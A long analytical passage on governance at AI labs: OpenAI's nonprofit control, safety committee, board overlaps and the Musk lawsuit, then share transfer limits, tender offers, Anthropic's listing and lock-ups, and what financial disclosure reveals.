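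OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. In an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as cloud supplier, though OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. In the 2026 funding round, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Outlook Business. No single supplier could now halt OpenAI's work so easily. But staff shares are worth far more than in 2023, and a future board would still have to worry about them.

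### The attempt to end nonprofit control

Within seven months of his return, Altman told some shareholders that OpenAI might become a for-profit company outside the nonprofit board's control. According to 매일경제's *오픈AI ‘영리법인 전환’ 검토, “비상장 주식 물량 풀릴 가능성*, a Korean newspaper report based on The Information's reporting, senior Microsoft executives favoured a fully for-profit company, which might give Microsoft a board seat and votes. Later that year, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps.

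In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at around $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as between 9% and 19% of the company. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

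Opponents argued that the plan rested on a misunderstanding of the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI was trying to build AGI, but its charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* put it in April 2025. On this view, no amount of money for hospitals or schools could replace authority over how OpenAI developed AGI.

In May 2025 the nonprofit's directors decided to keep control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to serious deliberation and discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the states a larger role, reporting that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

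OpenAI may also have accepted nonprofit control to protect itself from a takeover. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. There is more public evidence that OpenAI was responding to pressure from the states, but its leaders had their own reasons to accept a controller whose board they sat on.

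### The Foundation's shares and powers

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the business became OpenAI Group PBC, and ordinary shares replaced the capped stakes. The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

That percentage has probably fallen. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If investors received only new shares, each existing holder's percentage fell to 730/852 of what it had been. On this assumption, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at 22.3%, or about $190 billion. The table applies the same calculation to the other holders and assumes that Microsoft bought nothing in the round.

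| Holder | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About 23% |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | About 55% |

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares called Class N, so it does not shrink with the Foundation's stake. (Anthropic uses the same name for its non-voting stock.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors while it holds Class N shares, and it can remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit purpose, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or amend its charter in ways that particularly harm the Foundation's rights.

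Other shareholders can also remove company directors, but Not For Private Gain's reading of the charter suggests this will rarely matter. Removal takes two-thirds of the votes, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share has one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would have taken about 90% of the remaining shares in October 2025, and about 86% after the March round. The Foundation's opponents could not have reached either figure without Microsoft's shares. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

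The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025, so it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation has no private owners to enrich, but its directors may still be reluctant to give up money that could pay for medical research.

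The Foundation lost three protections it had under the 2019 structure. It had the right to all profits above the caps, and OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had also excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could decide that nobody should sell it. Without the full terms of the old caps and the new warrant, outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation received a fair price for what it gave up.

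### The safety committee

The Foundation kept the right to choose the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the company's charter also requires those directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, may weigh profit against safety.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes, including halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The California memorandum also required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The contract is not public, so outsiders do not know how many decisions it covers.

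Company managers still decide first whether a model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses the risks and the chief executive or his delegate makes the decision, as Stokel-Walker reported. The committee can then intervene, but only if it learns of a problem in time, and all of its members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

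The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. This is better evidence of a working safeguard than anything known about Anthropic's trust. However, Kolter gave few details, and a company may readily accept a short delay that does it little harm.

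Law professors Fan and Nguyen have proposed in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that corporate law require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the controlling nonprofit rather than the company it supervises, an advantage that such a law would not necessarily provide.

### The conditions set by Delaware and California

The attorneys general could bargain over the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit holds its assets for charitable purposes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity". She began her review in October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. Both obtained written commitments in return for not objecting, including the Foundation's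 control rights and the committee's powers. The table lists some of the other commitments and what was publicly known about them by the end of September 2026.

| Commitment | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Within a year, a second Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board | Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board |
| A majority of independent directors at the company | Altman is the only executive, but critics dispute the independence of others |
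| Free staff, technology and other resources for the Foundation | The agreement is not public |
| A public report at least once a year on progress toward the mission | OpenAI had not yet published the first |
| Regular meetings between OpenAI and the California attorney general | No public account of them |
| 21 days' notice to California before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, mission or Class N rights | No known event has required it |

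The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, had also joined the safety committee. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors outside the company's board. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which literally means someone already serving in October 2025. The difference hardly affects the rule's purpose, and a newcomer with relevant expertise may be better than an existing director who simply gives up a seat on the company's board.

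Several conditions depend heavily on OpenAI's own judgment. The company's board decides which of its members are independent. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers train directors to separate their duties to the company from their duties to the Foundation. OpenAI agreed to publish its charter, a 2018 statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that this promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

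The notice requirement gives California three weeks to study a proposed change and go to court if necessary, but it does not give the state a veto either. The Foundation must pay for the experts California uses in its review. Even so, neither OpenAI nor California can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's leaders would have to tell a public official before weakening the Foundation, whereas Anthropic's founders can apparently dissolve its trust with shareholders' support.

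### The same people on both boards

By the end of September 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, counting Christiano, and nine of them also made up the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings learn about problems sooner than outsiders do. Anthropic's trustees, by comparison, may know too little.

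The overlap makes it hard for the Foundation to judge the company independently. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to replace company directors. Kolter and Christiano can supply two, so at least four would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board. If the nine shared directors had approved a risky company plan, they would be reviewing their own decision when the Foundation considered it.

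The directors' outside interests add to the difficulty. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead financial companies that also buy from OpenAI. These ties do not prove that any director will put business first, but those whose companies rely on OpenAI's products may have a financial reason not to stop a release. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

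Altman's finances make independent scrutiny more important. He has no direct equity in OpenAI but owns stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which do business with it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which relied on the Wall Street Journal. He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he holds a large part of his wealth. The deal would have valued Helion at more than six times its previous valuation. Altman took no formal part in the decision, but his advocacy made some staff uneasy. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 had worried about how little they knew of his outside investments.

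The company's rules may also have made Altman harder to dismiss. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the directors who are not employees to vote to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The trade newsletter was relaying an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, so its account needs some caution. With eight such directors, dismissal would take six votes, and three directors could prevent it. The Foundation could replace company directors who refused to dismiss him, but this would take a majority of its own board, and most of that majority would have to be people who also sit on the company's board.

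Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That claim was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman, whatever the directors' motives. Kolter's testimony has since weakened the claim further. But the criticism is fairer of general business decisions than of safety. The writer Gill Whitehead noted in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many of the shared directors arrived after Altman's reinstatement.

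Even when nearly the same people sit on both boards, nonprofit control prevents investors from choosing directors and gives the people making decisions for the Foundation a duty to the public that state officials can enforce. It does much less to restrain management, because the people who would have to overrule the company mostly sit on its board. Not For Private Gain similarly concludes that if the directors are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's appointment rights mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

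### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to have a court remove Altman and undo the restructuring. He had co-founded OpenAI, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In a 2024 lawsuit, he argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business for private gain. He also sued Microsoft. In April 2026 he asked the court to award any damages, which he put at more than $150 billion, to OpenAI's nonprofit, and to remove Altman from its board and both men from their posts at the company, according to The News International's *Elon Musk moves to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI calls lawsuit ‘harassment’*.

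OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit and that AI research had become too expensive for one, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat, Vowing to Appeal the*. They also accused Musk, who owned a competing AI company, of trying to sabotage OpenAI. An earlier proposal of his own weakened Musk's claim to be defending nonprofit control. In early 2018 he had proposed taking charge of OpenAI through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

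On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed him three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two years to claim unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jurors found that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the case without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments.

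Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported a separate appeal, brought by his company xAI in a trade secrets case. Unless a higher court revives Musk's lawsuit, the two attorneys general are the main people who can enforce the nonprofit's duties.

The trial settled little, but it produced useful testimony about control. Lawyers asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, calling it a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation does not train models and has no obvious need for a research department, but Taylor chairs the body that is supposed to overrule the company on safety, and he described its work as giving money away. Kolter, by contrast, described a committee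 in the same organisation that delays releases. The difference suggests that the nonprofit's authority depends heavily on a few directors who treat oversight as their job.

### Votes after a listing

OpenAI has not disclosed how shareholder voting will work if it goes public. It gave no details of the listing's terms when it filed its confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, a summary of what was known in November, mentioned no special voting rights for Altman. He owns no shares directly, so he would need a new grant of shares to have such rights.

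The California agreement makes it difficult, but not impossible, for OpenAI to adopt a founder-controlled share structure like Meta's. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for its existing Class B stock. California must also get 21 days' notice if the change would materially reduce the Foundation's rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing. The Foundation's directors would decide whether to give up any of those powers, and most of them would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

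## Limits on selling shares

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors regardless of who owns the ordinary shares, but the company still decides who may own them. Anthropic applied a similar rule to its stock until it went public. Transfer limits can keep unwelcome owners out of a lab, but they also make staff depend on the company for the chance to sell their shares.

### How the limits work

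The strictest common limit is a consent rule, which requires holders to get the company's approval before they sell. Under a right of first refusal, which is milder, a holder can look for a buyer, but the company or its existing investors may then buy the shares at the price that buyer offered. The seller is paid either way, so the rule controls who becomes a shareholder without preventing anyone who has found a buyer from selling.

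Anthropic and OpenAI both require shareholders to get consent before selling. In a notice first published in February, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale its board had not approved "is void and will not be recognized on our books and records". The rule covered common and preferred stock and any interest in either. OpenAI (2025) had warned the previous July that it requires written consent for direct and indirect transfers. It treats a pledge as a transfer, so employees cannot borrow against their shares without permission. OpenAI said an unapproved sale would carry "no economic value" for the buyer and that a breach "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", which would also penalize the seller.

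Both companies also try to stop people from using special purpose vehicles (SPVs) to get around the consent rule. The newsletter OnlyCFO explains that an SPV pools many people's money for one deal and appears on the cap table as a single holder. A simple SPV can suit everyone involved, but some SPVs buy into other SPVs, each layer charges fees, and the company may not know who the ultimate investors are. Anthropic banned SPVs from acquiring its stock and told readers to assume that any indirect offer was invalid. OpenAI was a little less strict, conceding that not every offer of exposure to its shares was a problem.

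Staff who sell shares with the company's permission usually do so through a tender offer, in which the company also sets the date and price and decides who may take part.

Companies have ordinary reasons for such limits. The official comment on the Uniform Commercial Code, reprinted in the D.C. Code, mentions keeping control of a closely held company and complying with securities law. Limits can also help a company avoid public reporting, which a US company with more than $10 million in assets must begin once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who don't meet the regulator's tests of wealth or expertise. Most staff who received shares as pay don't count toward either number.

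### When Delaware law enforces them

Section 202 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company enforce a written limit on transferring its shares against a shareholder and anyone who later receives them. The company must state the limit conspicuously on the share certificate, or give notice of it if the shares have no certificates, according to the Delaware Code's *Restrictions on transfer and ownership of securities* (2022). The section expressly allows consent rules, rights of first refusal and "any other lawful restriction". A company may also bar particular groups from owning its shares, unless its choice of group is manifestly unreasonable. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 202* adds that a limit must be reasonable, and that someone who buys shares in breach of a valid limit gets no title to them.

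A careless company can lose this protection. If the share certificate doesn't mention a limit, the limit binds the holder only if they knew about it before acquiring the shares or agreed to it afterwards. *Stock Transfer Restrictions Should Be Conspicuously Noted* (2017), by the law firm Dorsey, describes a Delaware Court of Chancery case involving a company called Phixios Holdings. Phixios had emailed its stockholder agreement to a worker named Henry only after he received his stock, according to another law firm, Chapman. It later fired him and tried to revoke his shares, alleging that he had competed with the company or otherwise harmed it. Henry had never agreed to the terms, and he kept his stock.

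The ruling makes the labs' public warnings legally useful, because a buyer who has read one can hardly claim not to have known about the limit. But a warning published in 2026 would not by itself bind someone who bought unmarked shares in 2024 without knowing of any restriction.

The word "void" may also strengthen the labs' position. In *XRI v. Holifield* (2023), a man had transferred his stake in a private company to another entity to secure a loan. The lower court found that the company had in effect accepted the transfer, which would normally stop it from objecting later. The Delaware Supreme Court still held the transfer invalid because the company's agreement declared unapproved transfers void. XRI was a limited liability company, a form that gives owners unusually wide freedom of contract, so a court might be less strict about a corporation's shares.

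These legal powers did not end the trade in Anthropic's stock. In May 2026 the company named eight trading platforms in its notice. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) called this a crackdown, "at least rhetorically", and pointed out that many people may wrongly believe they own Anthropic shares. Several of the platforms objected. According to Quartz (2026), Forge said it never moved private shares without approval, Hiive said the issuer approved every transfer it handled, and Unicorns Exchange said it only matched buyers with sellers. By August only Unicorns Exchange remained on Anthropic's list.

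Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that some holders were marketing their existing stakes through special purpose vehicles (SPVs) even in the week of the listing. A company can refuse to register a buyer, but someone who invests through two layers of SPVs never asks the company to register them. The limits therefore give a lab much more control over who its official shareholders are than over who profits from its shares.

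### Rivals, hostile states and activists

Supporters of transfer limits argue that they protect a lab's mission by keeping out owners who could damage the lab. A rival with shares might learn the lab's plans, a hostile government might seek influence or secrets, and a bloc of activist investors might press the lab to drop expensive safety work.

Activists need votes, so keeping them out matters more when their shares would carry more votes. The consent rule protected Anthropic's founders before the listing, when outside investors could still have outvoted them.

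Anthropic's listing is a good test of how much the limits add. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, the company had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares, including 147 million that the banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and Anthropic had no veto over any of those buyers. But the founders hold about 61% of the general vote, so an activist fund could buy every share on sale and still be outvoted.

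Anthropic did not need transfer limits to keep control once it had the Class F share. It stopped screening ordinary owners when it took away their power to win a general vote, which suggests that screening and special votes are partly substitutes. A lab that dropped its limits without creating such votes would run a much greater risk of losing control. The OpenAI Foundation already has special votes through its Class N shares, so OpenAI's consent rule probably adds little to the Foundation's control.

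This test has only begun, because little more than a tenth of Anthropic's 13.4 billion outstanding shares were free to trade on the first day, including those that staff could sell immediately. But further sales should not change the result as long as the Class F share exists.

The argument about rivals does not fit the labs' conduct well. Google builds models that compete with Claude, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, yet both invested in Anthropic. Both hold non-voting shares, as Anthropic's other strategic investors do. Anthropic used its control over share ownership to choose which competitors could invest and on what terms.

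Shareholders without votes may still obtain information. Investors in private companies often negotiate for regular financial reports, and Delaware gives stockholders a right to inspect certain records for a proper purpose. A lab that prevents a rival from owning its shares denies it both. The lab could get much of the same protection by selling shares without extra information rights, and if it goes public, everyone can see its accounts anyway. The information that matters most for safety, such as how to build a dangerous model, would rarely appear in the financial reports or the records open to inspection.

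Foreign influence is a stronger reason to screen owners. A state with a large passive stake may still get meetings with executives, and may hope that the lab will need its money again. The US government reviews some foreign investments in sensitive technology, but purely passive stakes can fall outside that review. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for the stake held by the bankrupt exchange FTX, citing national security, even though those shares carried no votes. An Abu Dhabi state fund became the largest buyer. In this case, a transfer limit excluded buyers whom voting rules could not have excluded, but the result depended heavily on Anthropic's judgment about which governments were acceptable.

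Anthropic has now largely given up this protection for Class A shares, since a foreign fund can buy them on the Nasdaq. Anthropic had some choice over who bought them only during the offering itself. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported that its bankers told prospective investors it would favour existing backers when it allocated shares.

The last part of the defence is that, without a daily share price, employees may find it easier to concentrate on their work and be less tempted to judge a safety decision by its effect on their wealth. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, closed at $97.17 and finished the next day at $88.30. A holding worth $5 million at the offer price would have fallen from $6.7 million at the opening to $5.3 million at the second day's close. Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September, has encouraged them not to dwell on daily movements,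 according to IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider. That advice is sensible, but a ban on sales doesn't guarantee concentration either, because staff at a private lab can spend plenty of time wondering when the next tender offer will come.

### Tender offers and influence over staff

Whoever decides which employees may sell shares, and when, can use that power to reward or discourage them. In 2023, a pending tender offer gave OpenAI's employees a reason to want Altman back. Anthropic left approval of sales to its board, where the trust's appointees briefly held a majority from April 2026. In its warning, OpenAI requires the company's consent for sales but doesn't specify who gives it.

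The clearest evidence that a lab used equity to discourage criticism comes from OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, did not sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

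Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad powers to take back vested equity. She also reported that OpenAI had warned departing employees that they could not join future tender offers unless they signed.

Excluding an employee from tender offers could pressure her nearly as much as cancelling her shares, because she can't pay a mortgage with shares she isn't allowed to sell. The pressure is also harder to see, because the company can exclude her without cancelling anything.

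Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise. The next month, CNBC reported that OpenAI had capped former employees' sales at $2 million in earlier tenders while letting current employees sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then said it would give both groups the same limits. These changes removed the worst terms, but the company could still decide whether a sale would happen.

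Anthropic's record on this point is better but imperfect. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them and had never tied them to vested equity.

The OpenAI case partly supports the claim that private control entrenches leaders. Directors judging a chief executive need to hear from people who have worked for him, and the exit agreements gave many of those people a strong financial reason to keep quiet. But nobody has shown that Altman kept his job because they did, and there is no public case of OpenAI carrying out its threat to cancel vested equity. The threat also didn't depend on the transfer limit alone, because the power to cancel shares came from separate terms in the equity documents.

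The reported terms of later sales left less room for pressure on individuals. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of a person's shares, capped at $2 million, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. Current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years were eligible, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell shares they had held for at least two years, at a company valuation of $500 billion. CNBC reported that they sold $6.6 billion in shares, although the company had authorised $10.3 billion.

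A manager cannot quietly drop one critic from a sale if everyone with two years' service qualifies. The unused part of OpenAI's offer suggests that many staff were not desperate to sell, which weakens the idea that tender offers give a company great power over all of them. That power is greatest over people who hold almost all their wealth in the company's shares and need money soon, perhaps because they want to resign.

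### Anthropic's lock-ups

Anthropic's staff no longer need a tender offer to sell shares, but they cannot sell them all at once. A lock-up is an agreement by insiders and early investors not to sell for a period after a listing, usually to prevent a rush of sales from depressing the price. Anthropic's basic lock-up lasts 180 days for most holders and 365 days for the co-founders and certain others, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*. The company also agreed to a series of earlier release dates. The table combines those reported by Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

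| Holder | When they may sell |
|---|---|
| Buyers in the public offering | Immediately |
| Staff | 10% on the first day and 35% after the first results, due early in 2027; later sales under preset plans |
| Co-founders | Up to 29% of locked-up shares after first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days, whichever is earlier; the rest within a year of listing |
| Certain holders of more than 0.5% | Within a year, with some earlier releases |
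| Buyers of Class N in the private placement | No lock-up, but securities law restricts resale |

The co-founders also sold 23.6 million shares in the offering itself, for about $2 billion. That was about 1.4% of their holdings, compared with the 10% that staff could sell on the first day.

MarketWatch calculated that about 1.6 billion shares could be sold by 2 February, including 315 million that staff and non-founder executives could sell immediately. Another 1.7 billion can be sold once Anthropic publishes its annual results. These are maximum amounts, and many holders may keep their shares.

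The preset plans continue after the staff's early chances to sell end. In these plans, known as 10b5-1 plans, an employee commits in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale. Mint reported that Anthropic's staff must set up their plans in a five-day window around quarterly results and that many must then wait 60 days, twice what Mint says is the regulator's 30-day minimum. Companies normally reserve such plans for senior executives. Anthropic wants to discuss sensitive information openly with staff without exposing them to accusations of insider trading. Open discussion could help safety if it lets employees learn about problems early.

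While it lasts, a lock-up restricts staff as much as a consent rule does, but it gives managers much less leverage over individuals. Its main dates come from written agreements or follow financial results, so criticising the chief executive should not affect an employee's right to sell.

### A $5 million holding and a safety complaint

Suppose an employee has worked at a private lab for three years and has vested shares worth $5 million at the lab's latest valuation. She believes managers have ignored a dangerous test result. She has little cash and no approved buyer for her shares.

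Anthropic's 2025 buyback let employees sell up to 20% of their shares, with a cap of $2 million. On those terms, an employee with $5 million in shares could sell $1 million. She would have to keep the other $4 million until a later sale, which the company might not arrange for a year or more. If she worked at OpenAI, she could not use her shares as security for a loan without consent. Privately agreeing to give someone the proceeds later would also breach OpenAI's rules and might put her shares at risk.

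She can report the problem internally, and whistleblower laws may protect her if she goes further. But if she resigns and criticises the lab publicly, she will still depend on the people she criticised to arrange the next sale and let her take part. This can influence her decision even if they never threaten her and would treat her fairly, because she can't be sure beforehand how they will act.

If the same employee worked at Anthropic on the day it listed and held about 60,000 shares, they would be worth $5 million at the offer price. If the price stayed there, she could sell $500,000 worth on the first day and another $1.75 million worth after the company's first results. She would then have $2.25 million before tax without asking anyone to find or approve a buyer. If she stayed at the company, she could sell the remaining $2.75 million worth through preset plans as the lock-up allowed.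 If she resigned, the lock-up would still apply, but she would know when it ended.

After the listing, insider trading law forbids her to sell on her knowledge of the test result if it would affect Anthropic's share price and the public doesn't know about it. She also cannot properly set up a new trading plan while she has the information, though sales under a plan she adopted before learning of it could go ahead. The more serious the problem she complains about, the more likely she is to be barred from selling until the company discloses it. Disclosure may then lower the share price, and a 10% fall would take $500,000 off her holding if she had not begun to sell.

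These restrictions apply to anyone with the same information, and no manager can lift them as a reward for silence, so her bargaining position is better than it was before the listing. It is weaker if much of her pay has not yet vested, because she would normally lose that part by leaving, whether or not the company is listed.

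## What outsiders can see and enforce

The employee in that example can judge her lab because she has seen the test result. Outsiders depend on what the lab publishes, what courts and officials make it produce, and what leaks. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said in June 2026 that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" and called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs". It didn't name those things, so outsiders can argue for its staying private only from the general advantages of being private.

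### The case for staying private

A listed company reports its results every quarter, and its managers may put off worthwhile spending to meet investors' forecasts. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Most said they would avoid starting a project that added value if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast. Delaying a model for safety testing could be just as unattractive, because the delay reduces that quarter's sales and the harm it prevents never appears in the results.

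Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. He used swings in the Nasdaq index soon after filing to separate the effect of going public from differences in company quality. After listing, companies' own inventions became less influential, and skilled inventors left or produced less, though the companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside. A lab that relies on a few experienced safety researchers could lose them in the same way.

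Special voting rights only partly solve this problem. Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a lower share price makes staff poorer and new capital more expensive. Index funds will be slow to sell because they generally hold a share for as long as it stays in the index, whatever the latest results. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that these funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

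A private lab can also hold back a model and explain the decision only to its board and a few investors. A listed company has some of the same freedom, because US law doesn't require it to announce every important fact immediately. It must report certain events within days, publish regular results and avoid misleading investors. But it could quietly delay a model it had never announced, unless the delay made its earlier statements misleading or noticeably hurt its results.

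Trade secrets are a weaker reason to stay private. Securities law doesn't make a lab publish its training methods, and a company can usually black out sensitive contract terms that aren't material to investors. But disclosure can still hurt a company commercially. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss partly on $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than long-term supply. Suppliers can use that information in their next negotiations with the company.

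Staying private doesn't free a lab from investors either, though it changes who can press the lab for results. OpenAI has raised more than $185 billion since 2015 and will reportedly burn through more than $100 billion by 2029, so it will have to keep persuading investors to fund it. But it can show chosen investors figures that it keeps from everyone else, which a listed company generally cannot do.

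### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

The public had a financial interest in Anthropic long before it could read the company's accounts. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. People whose pension funds owned Amazon shares were relying on that valuation and had little means of checking it.

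Outsiders learned much about Anthropic from other companies. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, none of them made by Anthropic. Augment pointed out that the public learned Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for an xAI data centre in Memphis only because SpaceX disclosed the contract in its prospectus.

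Anthropic published its run-rate revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales. It had to explain the figure's weaknesses in its prospectus. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), run-rate revenue is seasonal, is not a forecast, and includes sales to customers whom Anthropic later cuts off for breaking its rules.

Full accounts also make it harder for a company to rely on its most flattering figure. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By standard accounting, it had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the net loss came from Anthropic's convertible notes and similar instruments, which became more valuable as the company did. Accountants record that increase as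 a loss to the company.

The difference is clearer in the third quarter. In late October, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies a profit of more than $1.8 billion. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November showed an operating loss of $567 million, including $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Both figures can be right, since adjusted measures usually leave out such charges, but a private company can leave the more favorable figure as the only public one.

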